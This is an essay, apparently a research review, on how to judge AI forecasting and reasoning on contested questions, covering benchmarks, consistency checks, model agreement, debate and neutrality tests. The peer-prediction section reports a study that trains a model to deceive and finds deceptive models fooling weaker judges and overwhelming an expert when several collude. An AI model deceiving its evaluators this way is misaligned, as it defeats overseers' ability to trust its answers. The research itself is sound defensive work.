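AI did well in early tests. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which presents two versions of a *Journal of Neuroscience* abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Language models picked the real one more often than neuroscientists did, and were more often right when they were more confident. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) then reported that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. This suggests that a model can predict results accurately on this test without reasoning about the brain as an expert would.

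Newer tests require more than choosing between two abstracts, and models do worse on them. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experiments in the natural sciences, found large gaps in the accuracy and calibration of leading models. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their test, CUSP, has 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions are of four kinds: whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, how the model itself would go about it, and when the result would appear. The table gives six models' results on advances published after their training data ended.

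| Model | Will it happen? (guessing: 50%) | By which method? (guessing: 25%) | Model's own proposal (out of 10) | Median lateness of predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months |
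| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months |

Models were often good at recognising the method that would work, but poor at judging whether the advance would happen. On that second task, every model scored below the 57% that answering "no" every time would have earned. Stronger models were much better at recognising methods, but this improvement did not extend to judging feasibility. When models had to propose a method themselves, their ideas were fairly plausible but seldom matched the one that succeeded. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for matching the successful method, at 3.3 out of 10.

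The feasibility scores may reflect problems other than poor foresight. Wu and colleagues could also test four of the models on advances published before the models' training data ended, which the models might have read about, and they scored between 48% and 50%. The models may not remember individual papers, or the questions may be too narrow. One question asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. It said no because so specific a finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was a sensible argument, but a paper had reported exactly that finding.

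People did better than GPT-4o on the same kind of question when both were given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. Human participants were right about feasibility 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and right about methods 67% of the time, against 40%. So the questions can be answered better than GPT-4o answered them. But the participants answered after many of the events had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have partly remembered the answer. GPT-4o was also one of the weakest models on methods.

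The models' predicted dates are late partly because CUSP includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly predicts five years. If a test includes only the advances that arrived in the first year, the forecaster will look about four and a half years late. The researchers have begun asking questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which avoids this problem. One was when an AI would reach 83% on a test of computer use; the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. An AI reached 83% in May, and every model had predicted a later date.

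### Predicting which research will matter

Laboratories already want AI to help with contested questions such as whether a line of research is worth two years of work. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 500 tasks in four areas of AI research. The tasks include predicting which direction will gain momentum, identifying the main obstacle in a field, ranking projects for a team, and choosing a conference for a paper. Models could consult only papers from before a cutoff in late 2025, and the researchers scored their answers against papers published afterwards.

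They compared plain models with AI agents that gather evidence in several steps. With GPT-5.2, the agents' answers were more persuasive than the plain model's (about 0.74 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.69), but matched later research hardly any better (0.64 to 0.65, against 0.62). The persuasiveness scores are estimates from a program trained on people's ratings of 1,200 answers. One answer had excellent support in the earlier papers but scored only 0.2 for matching later research. It ranked the gap in testing physical, or "embodied", AI last because the tools were immature, while the answer key ranked that gap first because it was holding the field back. Readers of an AI's report on an open question see its evidence and argument, and this result suggests that neither is a good guide to whether the conclusion will hold up.

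Tian and colleagues also looked for signs that the two models whose training data they couldn't inspect had seen the later papers. They searched 5,000 answers for names that appeared only after the cutoff, found 117 candidates, and judged on inspection that none was a leak. That rules out obvious leaks, but a model that had seen the papers could still favour a successful idea without naming it.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same design on more than 30,000 questions. Models received information about papers from 2021 to 2024 and had to predict which 2025 papers would attract the most citations, which would win awards, what researchers would work on next, and how well AI systems would do on benchmarks. Letting models search the evidence with software tools raised accuracy from near zero to about two-thirds on questions about researchers' work, and by about 10 percentage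 points on citations. It made little difference on awards, which depend on a committee's judgement. The best model placed 34% of the 2025 papers in the correct award tier out of four, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ye and colleagues call their test "semi-verifiable". Anyone can check a paper's citation count, but citations also depend on visibility and fashion, so they are an imperfect sign of quality. *ForeSci* has a similar limit, because its answer key records what researchers went on to work on, whether or not they chose well. In general, a later answer is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who gave it. For example, a test written in 1970 would have penalised a model that blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria, which were later found to cause many of them.

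### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasts of elections, prices and wars have clearer outcomes, and AI has improved at them quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has its professional forecasters compete against AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still people. In a separate Metaculus competition open to hundreds of entrants, an AI took first place for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

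ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human scores from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute itself says that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable as the gap grows. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters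 for autumn 2026.

The scores also depend on the information forecasters were given. For market questions, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The price summarizes prevailing opinion, so a forecaster who submits it unchanged resembles a model that repeats the consensus. Dominus (2026) calculated what such a forecaster would score in *The Copier Line*.

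ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Someone who says 70% about an event that happens gets 0.3², or 0.09. To make higher numbers better, the Forecasting Research Institute converts this into an index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. Dominus calculated in August 2026 that copying the market price would have scored 70.9 on the market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

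Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for some entries looking good by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when tested separately, which Dominus argues is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. This is modest evidence that an AI can improve on the prevailing view, of a kind that a benchmark of settled questions can't provide.

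About half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. A high score on these questions is weak evidence of skill on balanced ones. But forecasters did best relative to the price when it was closest to 50%, which is encouraging for their use on contested questions.

### When the question changes

People who argue about policy usually want to know what would happen if a government did something, not just what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters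 at such questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the question people care about. The economy might do badly after one party wins an election because a weak economy helped that party to win. Nobody can compare the same country with and without the party's victory to find out what the victory caused. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to measure what the decision caused and score an AI's prediction. Countries are more complicated than Freeciv, but the experiment could show how much less accurate AI predictions are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

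Accuracy can also fall in particular subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such miss doesn't show that the 5% forecast was wrong, and the yearly misses may all come from the same mistake about the speed of AI. But someone who relied on these forecasters' general record would have been badly misled about AI progress.

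### From next year to the next century

A question can also differ from the ones a forecaster has been scored on in how far ahead the event is. Over short periods, skill seems to persist. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

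The best evidence about much longer periods comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and forecast many nearer events. By the time of the follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on these questions correlated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

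A good short-term record didn't favour either side of the dispute about long-term risk. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for long-term questions, but nobody can check that until the outcomes are known. The test also had little chance of finding a relationship, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations and 38 questions are not many for ranking individuals.

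The tournament's other results suggest why someone might have one of the two skills without the other. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Someone who expects things to carry on as they are will therefore do well on most near-term questions, but that expectation is wrong when a catastrophe happens.

Which group forecast better also depended on the subject. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. On green technology, the superforecasters were closer. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A tournament's mix of questions therefore affects which group looks better overall.

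### Models that have read only old text

Testing long-term forecasts normally takes decades, but it could take an afternoon with a model whose knowledge stops decades ago, because the outcomes are already known. A modern model can't simply be told to ignore the outcomes in its training data. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs that models used knowledge of the outcome when they predicted election winners from candidates' biographies. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason to doubt claims that AI beats superforecasters on already-resolved questions, which is that many such studies report problems with leaked information.

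*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for this kind of leak. The researcher asks a model for an outcome, giving it only a company's name and a date. If the model's ordinary forecasts are most accurate in the cases where it can answer this question, memory is probably helping. As a control, the researcher repeats the test on outcomes from after the model's training, where the pattern should disappear.

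Estimates of how much leaks matter vary. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trained a separate small model for each year from 2013 to 2024, found that knowledge of later events significantly inflated forecasts of stock returns. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found a modest effect on stock forecasts made from news. The effect is probably larger for a famous scientific dispute, because far more people write about how it ended than about one company's share price on one day.

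Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back much further in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model called TypewriterLM on books, court records and parliamentary debates from 1700 to 1913. Later facts were hard to keep out because library stamps, catalogue entries and modern editors' notes had crept into the scanned books. Teaching the model to answer questions could also have let them in, since developers usually do that with examples written by people today or by modern AI. The team therefore accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1914. Another model, Talkie, was trained on text from before 1931 but correctly named the American president of 1936, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that later information had leaked in.

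To check the cutoff of models trained on old text, researchers gave these models and a modern one descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how probable each model rated the wording. The old models rated descriptions of events after their cutoff as less probable, while the modern model's ratings stayed roughly level. This confirms that the old models mostly lack information about later events. It doesn't show how well they could have predicted those events, because a description may get a low rating simply for its vocabulary.

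*Introducing talkie* describes plans to measure how forecasting accuracy changes with the size of the model and the distance of the event. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, highlights a harder test on the project's list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. An easier test would be closer to what people want from AI on contested questions. Researchers could give such a model Einstein's paper and his critics' arguments, and see whether it favours the theory without the 1919 eclipse observations that persuaded many physicists.

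For now, a failure on such a test would be hard to interpret, because the models are weak. TypewriterLM answered 27.9% of a set of hard school science questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. A smaller modern model scored 51.6%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the accuracy of its fixed-cutoff models as a conservative lower limit on what can be predicted. A success would mean much more, provided that no information from after the cutoff had leaked into the model.

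### Predicting what sealed archives will show

The origin of COVID-19 differs from the questions on ForecastBench because the event has already happened and only the evidence is missing. A forecast of next year's election, by contrast, can be wrong because something unexpected happens before the vote. Historians often have to judge past events with missing evidence, and *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they test their judgement by predicting what missing records will show, which it calls retrodiction.

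They point out that historians already fill gaps with guesses, usually without saying so. One concluded that Britain and the United States had effectively settled the matter of Britain's First World War debts in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused friction for decades. After the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, the historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that a great mass of earlier writing on the Soviet Union would have to be thrown away, however ingenious its guesses.

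Gill and colleagues suggest that historians could publish specific predictions, with their degree of confidence, before they visit an archive. They also propose tournaments in which organisers would collect newly released documents, describe the background to people who haven't seen them, and ask them to predict the contents. With enough predictions, the organisers could learn whether cautious historians do better than those with one grand theory, as cautious experts did in earlier forecasting tournaments.

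An AI could enter a tournament to predict what unreleased archive files will show, which would be one of the closest available tests of judgement on contested facts. The questions concern real events about which the public evidence is incomplete, and historians often dispute them. Leaked answers would be a smaller problem if the AI recorded its predictions before the release, because its training data couldn't include documents that nobody outside the archive had read. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, so organisers know roughly when the answers will arrive.

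The files that governments release may still differ from the ones they don't. Officials have less reason to withhold a file that embarrasses nobody, and some of the most important records no longer exist or were never written. An AI that predicts routine diplomatic papers well may be much worse at predicting what someone has tried to hide. Gill and colleagues accept that some predictions about the past can never be checked, and advise historians to focus on those that might be.

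For a dispute that may never end, that advice means asking an AI to predict smaller facts that could come to light. Nobody may ever prove how COVID-19 began, but China could release the early genetic sequences that the World Health Organization asked for. An AI could state now what it expects them to show, and if they came out, testers could score that prediction even if the origin was still in dispute.

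## What can be measured on contested questions themselves?

Researchers can't score an AI's prediction about sealed archives until someone opens them, but they can already check, for example, whether its answers are consistent with each other, whether other models agree with them, and whether they favour one side. These tests work on contested questions because they need no answer key. They don't measure accuracy, so it helps to ask what sort of system could pass each one and still be wrong.

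### Do the answers fit together?

A consistency check uses questions whose answers constrain each other. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and we can tell this before the tournament is played. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies such checks to chess, forecasting and law.

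The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). If White and Black exchange set-ups, the position is the same for the player to move, so the rating shouldn't change. In 400,000 positions from real games, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%. The program was less consistent about its recommended moves. Playing the move it considered best should barely alter its rating, but the rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of positions. In one master-level game, playing its recommended move cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to 0%.

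OpenAI's language models were much less consistent as forecasters. The table gives the share of cases with a large violation. For an event and its opposite, a violation is large if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
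| Forecasts of sports records and running totals should move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are now old, and GPT-4 was already much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each event together with its opposite, its failure rate on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fixing one kind of inconsistency therefore doesn't necessarily fix others.

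In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and decided again after the researchers changed the criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first and granted it when the record was worse. A second model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily, without changing the meaning, flipped half of its "no violation" decisions. Random tests can therefore miss instability in the part of a case that decides the outcome.

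Inconsistency proves that a system is wrong somewhere. To test whether consistency suggests that it is right, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compares consistency with accuracy on questions that later had answers. The paper measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, each paying a dollar if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

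Models that were more consistent generally forecast better. The best single check was whether a model's P(A) × P(B given A) equalled its P(A and B). Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. This check was a better guide to forecasting accuracy on these questions than error rates on MMLU, a broad exam with an answer key, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. The researchers tested only a small group of models from 2024, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

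When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the ten consistency checks, including those for opposites and rewording, but fails the one for conditional probabilities because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

A coherent dogmatist can pass all of them. Suppose two AIs have fixed and opposite views about the origin of COVID-19, and both expect that China's unreleased genetic sequences are twice as likely to point to the Wuhan market if the origin was natural (80%) as if it was a laboratory (40%). Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

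| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory origin | 95% | 5% |
| Natural origin | 5% | 95% |
| The sequences will point to the market | 42% | 78% |
| Laboratory origin, if they do | 90.5% | 2.6% |
| Laboratory origin, if they don't | 98.3% | 13.6% |

Each column is perfectly consistent. Both AIs also adjust their views in the right direction when they see the evidence, so they would pass a test that checks whether removing a piece of evidence changes the answer. But they can't both be close to the truth, and consistency checks can't detect a bad starting assumption.

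### Do other models agree?

People often ask several models the same question and trust the answer more if they agree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that we can infer more about their accuracy from logic alone when they disagree. Two judges who give different answers on a test can't both have a perfect score, whereas two who give identical answers could both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

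The rate at which two AI judges disagree limits how accurate they can both be. Suppose they rule on 100 yes-or-no cases and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so at least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes. An organisation that requires 90% accuracy would know, without an answer key, that at least one judge falls short, though not which one.

Corrada-Emmanuel shows that counting how often each judge gives each verdict can be enough to reveal errors without the right answers. GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and called the first better, the second better, or the pair a tie. The researchers called 10 pairs ties and GPT-4 called only 3. Whatever the right answers were, at least one of the two judges must have been right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three verdicts. This assumes that right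 answers exist, which may not be true of questions such as whether a post is "hate speech".

Agreement between models would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose five models are each right 60% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, and all five say yes. If their errors are independent and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If they always make the same mistakes, the other four answers add no information, so the probability stays at 60%.

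Real models are somewhere in between, and often closer to the second case than users might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, although the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as stronger ones. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

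*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. So as models improve, their agreement may become weaker evidence on the questions they still get wrong. Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a small comparison on 46 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers.

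The likely causes include overlapping training text, common misconceptions, and mistakes in the answer key. Overlapping text matters most on contested questions, where models may agree because they were all trained on more text from the side that wrote more.

All these studies needed an answer key to identify the errors. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. Nobody can calculate that for the origin of COVID-19. Anyone deciding how much weight to give to models' agreement on that question has to use a figure from settled questions, which again relies on the transfer assumption.

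### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is an economists' method for getting honest answers when nobody can check them. It scores each person's answer by how much it helps to predict what other people will answer, on the theory that someone who reports what they really know gives away information about what others know too. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. The method has three roles, and the models take turns in the first two:

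1. A "source" model answers the question.
2. A "target" model answers the same question separately.
3. A third model, the "expert", estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the source scores log 4, or about 1.4. If a misleading answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, the source scores log 0.5, or about −0.7. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score, because it only makes predictions and doesn't have to know the right answer.

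Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares the same background beliefs, each participant does best by answering honestly as long as the others do. When beliefs vary, the result still holds approximately if the pool is large and representative.

The experiments support the method as a defence against deception. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Models of various sizes acting as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

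Peer prediction was much less reliable as a measure of accuracy. The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher-scoring models tended to be less accurate. The researchers suggest that peer prediction resists deception better in the sciences because background beliefs vary less there. If so, it will probably work poorly on contested questions. For single answers, the correlation between score and correctness ranged from −0.16 to 0.19, depending on the expert. The researchers say that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities is simply right or wrong, which explains the small values but not the negative one.

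Deception can also succeed when enough of the models in a group are deceptive. In groups of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deception once two or more of the models were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, which is consistent with the other experiments.

Even if every model is honest, the proof guarantees only that they report what they believe. If most models believe something false, an answer that repeats it predicts the others' answers well. A dissenter might still score well by explaining the common mistake. For example, a doctor who suspected in 1980 that bacteria caused ulcers could also have predicted that colleagues would blame acid. But the doctor would get the same credit for that prediction whether or not the suspicion about bacteria was right.

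### Letting models attack each other's answers

Another approach is to count an answer as correct until someone finds a specific error in it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight models write a total of 352 mathematics problems for each other. A problem entered the test only if the solution by the model that wrote it survived criticism from the other models. Each of the others then tried to solve it, and the model that wrote it either accepted the solution or pointed to a particular mistake. Other models judged that criticism, and people decided whenever the judges were not unanimous.

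Checking whether one counterexample refutes one step is easier for people than marking a whole solution, and they can often do it even when they can't verify the full proof. The adjudication took about 90 hours of human work. A statistical model like the one examiners use for school tests then estimated each AI's ability and each problem's difficulty from the results.

Without an answer key, the test ranked the models in nearly the same order as three ordinary mathematics competitions that have one, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-5.2, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method can separate models of similar ability.

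A wrong solution passes if no critic finds the error. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of solutions to the same problem when neither had been proved wrong. In 4.2% of the pairs, the solutions contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models.

The method depends on errors that a critic can demonstrate, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether it would work in policy analysis or ethics. Weissman, for example, puts the chance that the proposed research produced a highly transmissible virus at 10%. A critic can object that no good record supports this number, but can't prove that it should have been 1% or 30%. If judges accepted "no good record" as a fatal criticism, every answer about the origin of COVID-19 would probably fail, and if they rejected it, answers with very different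 assumptions would pass. The method could still remove arguments with arithmetic mistakes, misquoted sources or internal contradictions. Many arguments about contested questions contain such errors, so this is useful even if several incompatible arguments survive.

### Claims that divide the public but not experts

Experts have settled some questions that the public still disputes, so answers to them can be checked. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific articles, for example, that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, talked with AI over three rounds, and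 then answered again. The AI was either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for a side chosen at random. The judges couldn't look at the sources the AIs cited.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

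Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a single adviser. The first figure is so large partly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, and the second could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the debate judges from people who had engaged thoughtfully with the single-adviser task, which may have slightly favoured debate.

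Debate made the judges' confidence only slightly more realistic. Their average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

AI judges saw the same kinds of debate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.8% with no persona to 77.3% when it played a person with particular demographics and beliefs about COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew that persona. A much smaller model with no persona scored 70.7%. Some of these claims might have appeared in GPT-4o's training data, so part of its accuracy could be recall. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. But 146 of the climate claims were true and 37 were false, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

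This is reasonable evidence that debate can move people towards what experts already know, including people who distrust the experts. It doesn't show that debate would help when experts disagree. The researchers gave the debaters articles to cite, and report that sources for the true side were abundant, while sources for the false side often had to be found on unreliable websites. The AI defending the truth therefore had better material. In a dispute among virologists, both debaters could cite good journals, so skill in arguing might count for more.

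### Neutrality

If no one can show which side is right, a developer might settle for a model that doesn't favour either one. Neutrality can be measured, but the result depends on the task. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether parallel universes exist. They gave five models the option of a neutral answer, and on most subjects the models often chose it when answering directly. When the models instead judged between two short arguments, one for each side, with the option of declaring a tie, the share of neutral responses on controversial questions fell by 79 to 96 percentage points.

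Picking a winner may sometimes be reasonable, since one argument can be better than another even if the question is open. But the share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models had written the arguments. A chatbot that is neutral in conversation can therefore be partisan as a judge, so an organisation that wants an AI to decide disputes should test it in that role and not rely on how it talks about politics.

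AI companies mostly test how their models discuss contested questions. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to politically charged. An AI grader checks the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing to answer. A month later, Anthropic published a test built on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, for example to explain why the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare is better. A model scores well if it helps equally thoroughly and willingly with both requests. A Claude model acting as grader rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

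These tests can detect a model that writes an enthusiastic essay for one party and a reluctant paragraph for the other. But they also give full marks to a model that argues equally well for a true claim and a false one. That matters for a question like whether vaccines cause autism, though it may not matter for healthcare, where much of the disagreement is about values.

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that a model should be a nonpartisan tool and not slant its answers towards an ideology.

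Accuracy and neutrality are compatible when the evidence is balanced or the dispute is about values, but they can conflict when one side has more of the facts right. Suppose two parties each favor 50 factual claims, and 30 of the first party's claims are true but only 20 of the second's. A perfectly accurate model would endorse 30 claims from the first party and 20 from the second, and would look biased to anyone counting endorsements. A model that endorsed 25 from each would look neutral but be wrong about at least 10 claims. Nobody knows the real proportions, and each party would dispute any estimate. Fulay and colleagues found that training models to prefer true statements shifted their political leanings, so a developer who pursues one principle may compromise the other.

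One way to reduce the conflict is to define neutrality as applying the same standards to both sides, without requiring equal conclusions. A tester could describe a study of gun laws to a model twice, with the same methods and sample size but opposite results, and ask each time how strong the evidence is. If the model calls the study convincing only when its results favour one side, the model is biased, whatever the truth about gun laws. The test needs no answer key and doesn't penalise a model for reaching a conclusion. A model could still pass by trusting every published study too much.

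## Does agreement on clear moral and philosophical cases show good judgement on disputed ones?

China may one day release records that show how COVID-19 began, but later events can't settle moral disputes such as whether abortion is wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether such disputes have true answers at all. Yet people agree about many moral cases, for example that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement. When an AI agrees with us about those cases, we may be inclined to trust its judgement on disputed ones. Moral philosophers make much the same inference when they test a theory against clear cases and then apply it to hard ones.

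### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls looked for a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests, and he began by choosing the judges. A competent judge is at least normally intelligent, knows the facts of the case, weighs reasons with an open mind, tries to allow for personal prejudice, and can imagine what each party's interests mean to that party. Rawls deliberately left the judge's principles out of this definition. He hoped to support principles by showing that competent judges apply them, which would be circular if he had picked the judges for holding them.

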